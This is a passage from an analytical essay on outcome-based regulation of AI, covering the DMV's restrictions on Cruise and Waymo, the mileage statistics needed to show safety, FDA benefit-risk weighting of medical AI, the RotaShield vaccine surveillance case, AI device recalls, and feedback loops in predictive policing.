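One crash is poor evidence of a crash rate, but it can be quite informative about how a car behaves, which was the basis of the DMV's argument. Every Cruise car ran much the same software, so the others would probably have tried to pull over too, whereas one human driver dragging a pedestrian tells us almost nothing about other drivers. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023), the city had asked the CPUC to let robotaxis expand only in increments. This crash might still have happened with a smaller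 fleet, but fewer cars would have had the fault.

The missing footage probably did more lasting damage, because the DMV relies on companies for most of its data. If Cruise would leave out the worst part of a crash that the authorities already knew about, the DMV had little reason to trust its reports of events nobody else had seen. For this reason, it makes sense that the current rules still allow immediate suspension for misrepresentation, even when the hidden event was minor.

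### Waymo's freeways, November 2026

The DMV restricted Waymo less severely, and acted before anyone was hurt. In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. It resumed the rides later in the year.

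On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways under either its deployment permit or its driverless-testing permit.

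The DMV told KQED that the driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). It said restrictions and corrective measures after the May incidents had not stopped this. Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these cities and the two Californian areas as the only places where Waymo had offered freeway rides. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel.

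The restriction appears to still be in force, as there was no report by early December 2026 that the DMV had lifted it. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no timeline.

Waymo emphasised that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also called the episodes largely isolated. The DMV therefore acted on precursors alone, and it is reasonable to ask whether that was proportionate. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, and nobody has published how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly, so their failure rate can't be compared with that of human drivers. Some passengers will also have switched to cars with human drivers, who may be more dangerous on the same freeway.

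Still, the DMV had a good case. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which suggests a shared fault more than bad luck. More importantly, the incursions continued after a recall that was meant to end them, so Waymo had been wrong to think its fix worked. And the company's main evidence of safety, its crash record, covers only city streets.

### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

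In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers' death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles, the figure given in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of their report. Putting that rate into the rule of three gives the required mileage n:

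n ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. In 2016, the longest record of any developer was about 1.3 million miles.

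Showing a modest improvement takes far longer, because a fleet that is only slightly safer than people will have many deaths as well. Suppose the human rate is H and the fleet's true rate A is 20% lower. Over n miles the fleet can expect nA deaths, and chance moves that number up or down by about √(nA). For 95% confidence, the gap between the deaths expected of human drivers and those of the fleet has to be at least 1.645 times this variation:

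n(H − A) = 1.645 × √(nA)

n = 1.645² × A / (H − A)² ≈ 5 billion miles

At that distance, human drivers would have caused about 54 deaths and the fleet about 44. The fleet would still have only a 50% chance of passing, because half the time it would have more deaths than its average. For an 80% chance, it would need to drive about 11 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes the 5 billion figure to RAND and objects to the method, because the bell curve it relies on is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters little with 44 deaths but a lot with one or two. The number of miles needed also depends on how much safer the cars are, and it reaches billions only if the improvement is small. If their true death rate were 80% below the human rate, an exact calculation gives them a 75% chance of having no more than one death in 435 million miles, which would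 be enough to show that they are safer than human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, because existing fleets would take tens or hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Ladkin (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that aerospace engineers had met the same problem more than twenty years earlier. California's staged permits let companies accumulate the remaining miles in commercial service. This doesn't solve the problem of demonstrating safety before release, so passengers and other road users bear some of the risk that the cars are unsafe.

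### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 183 instead of about 1,024. With that many crashes, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, so the important question is whether the estimate for human drivers is right.

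Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on city streets, excluding freeways. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe this matching by vehicle type, road type and location in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded districts tend to have more crashes.

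The comparison also has to use the same unit for human drivers and Waymo's cars. An average crash in the police data involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing human crashes per mile with crashed Waymo cars per mile would make the human rate look nearly twice as good as it is. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both.

Waymo's largest adjustment raises the human rate to account for injury crashes that go unreported to police, which federal researchers estimate at 32% of the total. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The correction is sensible, but it uses a national estimate, and under-reporting may differ between cities.

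The advantage also varies a lot by area:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

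Waymo's crash rate is similar in every city, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers over Waymo's total mileage. The overall reduction therefore depends substantially on San Francisco's benchmark. Without that city, it would be about 73%, which is still large.

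A common objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, which seems fair if its rides replace average driving. But the rides may mostly replace taxis and ride-hailing, for which there is no good public data. The age of the cars appears to matter little. In a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

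Waymo's cars also sometimes travel with nobody inside to injure. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were down by 82% too.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, from crash reports that it must file with the federal government and that others can check. An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a smaller advantage over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. The two results are compatible because the institute also counted minor crashes and used an earlier period. Together they make it very likely that Waymo's cars are safer than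 average drivers on city streets, but the exact margin is uncertain.

### From injuries to deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. RAND's arithmetic supports this. With no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the 1.09 for human drivers. With one death, it would be about 1.75. The comparison is also imprecise, because RAND used a national average that includes rural highways, while Waymo's miles come from cities.

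Injury crashes serve as a proxy for deaths because they are far more common. Over the same 271.3 million miles, there would be perhaps three deaths at the national rate, but about a thousand injury crashes at the human rate in Waymo's cities. The proxy works if injury crashes are about as likely to be fatal with driverless cars as with human drivers.

There is some evidence that Waymo's driverless cars are less likely to be in serious crashes. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 Waymo expected, and their advantage seems to grow with severity. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, although Waymo ran the simulation, and human drivers had caused all the crashes.

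Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. Head-on crashes are often deadly, but Waymo had too few to support a firm conclusion, with nine that set off an airbag against 13 expected. A proxy built from past crashes can also miss a new kind of failure. Few human drivers would pull over with a person under the car, as Cruise's software did, so no human benchmark would have revealed that flaw in advance.

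### New software, new cities and new roads

All these calculations treat Waymo's cars as a single driver, although the software changes often. Roughly half of the 271.3 million miles date from the nine months after September 2025, when CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) put the total at 127 million. Waymo pools all versions because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part to draw conclusions.

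Pooling results over time can hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes through March, at about 220 million miles. If a bad update had doubled the injury rate for the next three months, the total would have risen from about 147 crashes to about 215, but the reported reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. A regulator would do better to look at each new period separately, or to use the continuous statistical surveillance common in medicine.

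This is practical for injuries. Waymo drove about 51 million miles in that quarter, or nearly 4 million a week. Average human drivers would have had about 15 injury crashes over a week's distance, so an update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would show up quickly. This is not feasible for deaths at present, because a new version would need about 16 months without a death to reach 275 million miles at the same pace, and Waymo would have replaced it long before then.

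In California, a company needs an amended permit to run its driverless cars in a new area or on a new type of road, raise their top speed by more than 15 mph, add a vehicle model or change its hours. To get the amendment, it must drive at least 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. The California DMV does not list ordinary software updates among these changes, and it requires companies to certify that they will make the updates needed for safety. This lets companies fix known faults without waiting for approval, but it also means that a company largely decides for itself whether new software is safe to run under a permit it got with an earlier version.

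A new place can be as big a change as new software. Analysts point out that the crash data come from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The cars have done best at intersections and around pedestrians, and freeways have fewer of both. Freeway speeds are also much higher, so a car's mistakes there could be more serious even if it makes fewer of them.

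Miles driven are also a poor measure of how much a car has been tested for the fault that led to the freeway bar, driving into construction closures. The risk depends on how often a car meets a closure and how often it then drives in. Suppose a car meets one closure every 1,000 miles. The 25,000 miles required for a new road type would include about 25 closures, and a car that handled all 25 correctly could still have a failure rate as high as 11%. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures, all handled correctly, or 3 million miles. Waymo could gather this evidence faster by sending cars with a specialist at the wheel to known roadworks, and by staging closures on a test track.

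## Medical AI: weighing several harms and benefits

California judges driverless cars mainly on crashes and near misses, and its rules don't require the DMV to weigh these against any benefit. Medical regulators have to weigh harms against benefits, because almost every useful treatment harms some patients and every test gives some wrong results. They have long experience of weighing different kinds of outcomes in one decision. Their methods also suit AI that reads scans or predicts illness, although there is still little evidence about the outcomes of using such AI.

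### The FDA's benefit-risk framework

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes how its reviewers reach those decisions for drugs and vaccines. They fill in a table with four rows: the condition, the current treatments, the product's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each row, they record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions. They then weigh the rows together to reach an overall conclusion.

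The rows on the condition and its treatments stop reviewers from judging a risk in isolation. The FDA accepts more risk from a drug for a deadly disease with no other treatment than from a preventive medicine for healthy people. It also considers how severe and reversible a harm is, and whether patients can tell early that a drug isn't helping them and stop taking it. For opioid painkillers, it counts harm to people who were never prescribed the drug.

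The FDA calls the final step a qualitative, subjective judgment. A company may submit a calculation that combines benefits and risks, or a model of how a test's missed diagnoses would affect public health, but these only inform the decision. Reviewers can therefore consider facts that no model includes, but the reasons for their disagreements are harder to identify. Two reviewers could fill in identical tables, reach opposite conclusions, and be unable to say which outcome they valued differently.

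### Scoring and weighting the outcomes

Multi-criteria decision analysis makes those values explicit. The analyst lists the outcomes that matter and scores each option on each outcome, here from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Each outcome also gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. An option's value V is the weighted sum of its scores:

V = Σ wᵢ·vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the option's score on outcome i and wᵢ is the weight of that outcome.

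Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people a year for cancer, 8,000 at its city site and 2,000 at a rural clinic with an older scanner. About 1% of them have cancer. Radiologists currently read every scan and miss 20% of cancers at each site. The hospital tests an AI that clears low-risk scans on its own and leaves the rest to radiologists. The share of missed cancers falls to 10% in the city but rises to 30% at the clinic, perhaps because the AI was trained mostly on scans from newer machines. The hospital can have radiologists keep reading every scan, use the AI at both sites, or use it only in the city.

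| Outcome per 10,000 people | Scores 0 at | Scores 100 at | Radiologists only | AI at both sites | AI in the city only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 25 | 5 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| False alarms | 600 | 200 | 400 | 500 | 480 |
| Radiologist hours | 500 | 0 | 500 | 200 | 260 |
| Gap in miss rate between sites (percentage points) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Take the choice between radiologists only and AI at both sites. Suppose the hospital gives missed cancers a weight of 0.50, false alarms 0.20, and radiologist hours and the gap 0.15 each. Then:

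Radiologists only: 0.50 × 25 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.15 × 100 = 37.5

AI at both sites: 0.50 × 55 + 0.20 × 25 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.15 × 20 = 44.5

With the original weights, the AI scores higher than the radiologists. If the hospital moves 0.10 of the weight from missed cancers to the gap, the radiologists score higher, 45 to 41, although no outcome has changed. The decision switches to the radiologists when the weight on the gap passes about 0.21.

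Both sets of weights are defensible. The AI would find six more cancers a year, which supports the first set. But it would also create a new inequality, and rural patients may already get worse care in other ways, which supports the second.

Weights are easier to debate once they are converted into trade-offs. Under the first set, each missed cancer lowers the total value by 2.5 points and each false alarm lowers it by 0.05, so the hospital is treating one missed cancer as equal to 50 false alarms, or to 83 hours of radiologists' time. Under the second set, one missed cancer equals 40 false alarms or 67 hours. A weight also depends on the range of its scale. If the scale for missed cancers ran from 25 to 15 instead of 25 to 5, a weight of 0.50 would make each cancer count twice as much. A committee therefore has to see the range before it can give a meaningful weight to missed cancers.

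The hospital doesn't have to settle the argument over the weights, because using the AI only in the city scores well ahead of both alternatives under either set (54.7 under the first and 54.2 under the second). The FDA does something similar when it approves a drug only for the patients whose benefits outweigh their risks. Narrowing an access grant can be more productive than debating the weights, provided that the hospital can separate the groups. A restriction by scanner is easy to apply, but if the AI did worse on patients of one ethnicity, a similar restriction would mean treating people differently by ethnicity, which raises legal and ethical problems.

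The clinic's figures are also very uncertain, because the difference between six missed cancers and four, out of 20, could easily be due to chance. To reliably distinguish a 30% miss rate from a 20% one, the hospital would need about 290 cancers read with the AI and 290 read without it, or 29,000 clinic screenings each way. It would need fewer if the AI and the radiologists read the same scans. For small groups, the outcome that decides the case will often be the one with the least data.

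Cruder scores add another source of error. The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project and a Johns Hopkins laboratory, suggests that regulators score AI harms and benefits from 1 to 5. It pairs ten categories of harm with ten of benefit, such as misdiagnosis with better diagnosis. The framework warns that a 4 is not exactly twice a 2, yet it also suggests taking weighted averages, which only make sense if the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The scores therefore seem good enough for choosing which uses of AI deserve a regulator's attention, which is the framework's purpose, but not for setting a permission.

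### Who chooses the weights

Everyone involved in the hospital's decision has an interest in how the harms and benefits are weighted. The AI's maker would like false alarms to have little weight. The finance department will care about radiologist hours, and the clinic's patients will care about the gap.

Patients are the obvious people to ask how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, since they experience both. The FDA accepts studies of patients' preferences, which measure how much of one outcome people would give up for another. It wants representative samples, and considers the studies most useful when patients disagree with each other or are likely to value benefits differently from doctors. But patients have no special authority over how much a hospital should spend, and an average preference can hide a disagreement between people who dread cancer and people who dread unnecessary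 biopsies. SCSP leaves the weights to each sector's regulator and recommends a public register of assessments on which anyone can comment.

Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the outcomes. Otherwise they can choose 0.15 or 0.25 for the gap to get the answer they want. The FDA asks companies to specify benefit-risk analyses in advance for a similar reason, to reduce the potential for bias.

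### Who bears the harm

A weighted sum lets one patient's gain offset another's loss. With the AI at both sites, cancer is missed in eight fewer city patients and two more clinic patients, but the total shows only a net gain of six. The same objection applied to the hiring tool, where an employer's saved time could not justify an unfair rejection.

Giving some weight to the gap only partly solves the problem, because enough saved hours could still outweigh a gap of any size. It also penalizes improvements that leave nobody worse off. For example, using the AI only in the city leaves the clinic's patients no worse off, but that option scores 60 on the gap instead of 100 because only city patients benefit.

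A floor handles both problems. The hospital could rule that no group's miss rate may rise above its present level, even if the weighted sum improves, and then use the sum to choose among the remaining options. That would rule out using the AI at both sites but allow using it only in the city. SCSP permits a comparable rule, under which a single category of harm above a threshold is enough to trigger regulatory attention. However, a floor can block a large gain for many patients to prevent a small loss for a few, and with only 20 cancers a year at the clinic, the miss rate there would often rise above its present level by chance. Still, a floor with an allowance for chance seems better than relying on the sum alone, because the hospital would have to look at each group separately.

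Adding up harms and benefits can also deny a benefit to a minority. The FDA would refuse a drug that does more harm than good among its intended patients overall, even if some of them wanted it and would benefit, when no one can identify those patients beforehand.

### RotaShield: a rare harm that the trials could not settle

The hospital had figures for every outcome when it set its weights, but the deciding harm from the vaccine RotaShield could be measured only after hundreds of thousands of infants had received it.

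In August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine that protected against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. Chance could easily explain the difference. Later studies put the added risk at roughly 1 in 10,000 infants, so trials of this size would have produced about one extra case. Even if no vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, the trials could have ruled out only risks above about 1 in 3,300, by the rule of three.

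By early July 1999, doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, and the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception. Twelve of the infants fell ill within a week of a dose. But some infants develop the condition without the vaccine, and 14 to 16 cases would be expected in the week after a dose by chance, so the reports showed no excess. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was still worried, because doctors report only a fraction of the cases they see and these clustered soon after vaccination. On 16 July it recommended suspending the vaccine, and a controlled study later confirmed the risk. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

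Whether that decision was right depends heavily on where a child lived. RotaShield would cause about 100 obstructions per million vaccinated infants. In the United States, with about 4 million births a year, rotavirus put roughly 50,000 children in hospital annually and killed a few dozen. If the vaccine prevented 80% of severe cases, a million vaccinations would avoid about 10,000 hospital stays and perhaps eight deaths. In the poorest countries, rotavirus killed about 1 child in 250. Even if the vaccine prevented only half of those deaths, a million vaccinations would save about 2,000 lives, while the obstructions would kill about 100 infants if every one were fatal.

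By these rough figures, the vaccine saves more lives than it takes in both places, but the net gain is much smaller in the United States. If we compare only hospital stays, withdrawing it there makes sense only if an obstruction caused by the vaccine counts for about 100 times as much as a hospital stay caused by the virus. That weight isn't absurd, since early estimates of the risk were higher, the infants had been healthy, and a scandal might have put parents off other vaccines. But the American decision also made health ministries in poor countries reluctant to use the vaccine. Replacements arrived only around 2006, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each. In the meantime, rotavirus killed roughly half a million children a year, although no vaccination programme would have reached all of them.

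### Testing the data as they arrive

The CDC could have found the problem sooner with health records that show both the cases and the number of children vaccinated, because analysts could have compared the two every week. But frequent checking raises the chance of a false alarm. If analysts test accumulating data 50 times, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, they have about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm.

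Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, to control this. Let μ be the number of cases that the background rate predicts among the children vaccinated so far, and c the number observed. Whenever c is above μ, the analyst calculates:

LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

This log-likelihood ratio compares how well the background rate fits the data with how well the best-fitting higher rate does. An older version required the analyst to guess the higher rate in advance, and worked slowly if the guess was wrong. The test raises an alarm when the ratio passes a limit, which the analyst sets so that the chance of any false alarm during the whole surveillance period is 5%. If surveillance will stop once ten cases would be expected at the background rate, the limit is about 3.5.

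For RotaShield, the background rate predicts about 2 cases per 100,000 infants in the two weeks after a first dose. Suppose the vaccine adds 10 more. If cases arrive at the average pace, the fourth appears after about 33,000 infants, when μ is 0.67:

4 × ln(4/0.67) − (4 − 0.67) ≈ 3.8

That is enough for an alarm after 33,000 first doses, whereas doctors gave 1.5 million doses before the suspension. The method is much slower for small effects. If the vaccine only doubled the background rate, the method would need data from about 450,000 infants to raise an alarm. An alarm doesn't prove that the vaccine is responsible, because a coding error or a wrong background rate can also cause one.

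### How AI devices reach patients and change afterwards

AI medical devices usually enter the US market on less evidence than vaccines do. Nearly all go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Like the EU's conformity assessment, this check happens before sale. It doesn't require the maker to test the device prospectively on patients. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices.

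An AI device can also change after clearance, when its maker retrains it. A significant change normally needs a new FDA review. Since December 2022, the law has let a maker instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will build and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without another review.

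The maker of the hospital's cancer AI could plan to retrain it on images from older scanners. The plan might allow a release only if the new version misses no more than 20% of cancers on a fixed set of these images and no more than 10% on images from newer scanners. A version that failed either test would need more work or a new review. Such a plan is more predictable than California's rules for driverless cars, which set no such standard for ordinary software updates. However, the evidence in these plans usually comes from test images rather than patients. A plan could also require good results in use, for example at one hospital, before the other hospitals received the update.

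Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists guidance on these plans for medical devices in general among the FDA's priorities for 2026. It also notes that the agency has relaxed its oversight of tools whose reasoning a clinician can review independently. The EU's draft guidelines for the AI Act seem to take the opposite approach, since a hiring tool stays in the high-risk tier even with a human reviewer.

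### Recalls and missing validation

If an authorised device turns out to be faulty, its maker can recall it, either to correct it or to remove it from use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, many of them repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

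*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within 458 days.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference shrinks once the analysis accounts for other device features. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The type of device seems to matter more. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, but 2.1% of standalone software. Both papers draw their samples from the FDA's list of AI devices, and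 the samples overlap heavily, so neither paper independently confirms the other. Missing validation is a reasonable warning sign, but neither paper shows that a clinical study prevents recalls.

Both papers also lacked a measure of how much the devices were used. Lee and colleagues report that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and suggest that investor pressure may lead companies to rush products to market. But large companies probably also sell to more hospitals, so faults in their devices have more chances to appear. Nobody can separate these explanations without data on use.

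An absence of adverse-event reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. Manufacturers must report certain problems to an FDA database called MAUDE, and clinicians can report them voluntarily. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing on 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may exist under names that the search didn't match.

There is even less published evidence on unequal error rates. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found clinical studies for only 13 of the 43 recalled devices. One of those studies reported results by sex, and two reported them by age. A hospital that wanted to put a weight or a floor on differences between groups would usually have to collect the data itself.

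Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. This would be outcome-based access with a deadline, and it would give makers a strong reason to collect the missing evidence. But patients could lose a good device because a small company couldn't afford the study.

### Measuring performance in use

The FDA hasn't yet gone that far. In January 2025 it said in draft guidance that AI devices may get worse over time and that makers should generally have a plan for monitoring them, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The guidance would be only a recommendation even if finalized. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finishing it among its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

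In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, whose outputs are hard to test exhaustively. Its discussion paper would sort these devices by what the AI does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how serious an error would be. These categories resemble fixed tiers, but Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

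That exchange is fair to patients only if the monitoring happens and the FDA can act on it. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the ideas for controlling devices after sale may need new legal powers, whereas those for controlling them before sale appear to fit existing processes. If the FDA relaxed its initial checks before it had those powers, patients would take on more risk without the promised protection. Delay also harms patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers, but the point is sound, because the hospital would miss the six extra cancers its AI would find if nobody were allowed to use it.

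The FDA has also hired ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, to track AI devices across US hospitals. Yesil reports that ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, and will analyse 12 months of data and post the results on public dashboards.

Pooling data between hospitals would help most with harms to small groups. If the cancer AI really raised the clinic's miss rate from 20% to 30%, MaxSPRT would need about 17,500 screenings to raise an alarm, which is almost nine years' worth at one clinic. A hundred similar clinics would do that many in about a month. The alarm would come later than that, because doctors often discover a missed cancer only when the patient develops symptoms.

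A hospital also needs someone to act on the alarm. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urges hospitals to decide, before they install a device, who has the authority to take it offline. He also doubts that a nominal human check offers much protection. A hospital that has clinicians glance at every X-ray an AI has read still doesn't know how often they catch the AI's serious errors. It could measure this by slipping scans that the AI is known to have misread into the clinicians' normal work and counting how many of the errors they notice.

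## Predictive policing: how decisions distort the record they rest on

Police have no complete list of a city's crimes to check their records against, whereas a hospital can test its clinicians with scans it already knows the AI misread. Police know about crimes that residents report or officers find, and officers find crimes where their commanders send them. If software uses those records to choose the next patrols, each decision changes the data for the next one. This feedback loop can make the record misleading even when every entry is true.

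Predictive policing uses past crime data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, the term became popular in the late 2000s, and in 2009 the US government paid seven agencies to develop forecasting models.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Each recorded crime raises the crime forecast for its location, and the effect fades with time. Every day the software flags the places with the highest forecasts for extra patrols.

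Lum and Isaac compared Oakland's police records with an estimate of drug crime that didn't come from the police. They made the estimate by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city, yet police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly poor and non-white areas as elsewhere. When they ran PredPol on the police records, it flagged the same areas. Black residents would have faced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

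They then simulated the loop by adding 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the software sent patrols and feeding the larger number into the next forecasts. The gap between the higher forecasts for the targeted areas and those for the rest of the city kept widening.

The health survey shows where drug users live, which may not be where they buy or use drugs. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that the loop would arise even if the police started with representative data. The Markup (2021) points out that the study didn't use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. The 20% was also an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the loop's effect but not its size.

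### An urn with two colours

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of balls is both the crime record and what sets the odds of each area being patrolled.

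Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. If 70% of the balls are red, the officer spends 70% of days in A, so on average 70% of the crimes the officer finds are there. New records match the existing split, whatever it is, so they don't move it back towards half. Chance shifts the split while the urn holds few balls, but it settles as more are added. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 609 and 379 balls, the historical counts for two Oakland areas, the split will stay close to 62%, even though the areas have equal crime.

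If the rates differ slightly, the urn does worse. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. B should get 52.4% of patrols. But at any split, B's share of the new records is a little higher than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. By a rough calculation, an urn that starts with equal counts would need to hold billions of times as many balls as it started with before B got 90% of the patrols. The loop is faster when the crime rates are further apart, or when the system discards old crimes, because each new crime changes a small record more. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimated drug use in the two Oakland areas, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and removed 1% of the balls each round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the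 busier area's share of patrols approached 100%, instead of the 56.7% that would have matched its share of drug use.

### Correcting for where the police went

The fix is to discount the crimes that officers found because someone had sent them there. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the police discard 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. With crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the records they keep are then in proportion to:

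A: 0.9 × λ_A × 0.1 = 0.09 λ_A

B: 0.1 × λ_B × 0.9 = 0.09 λ_B

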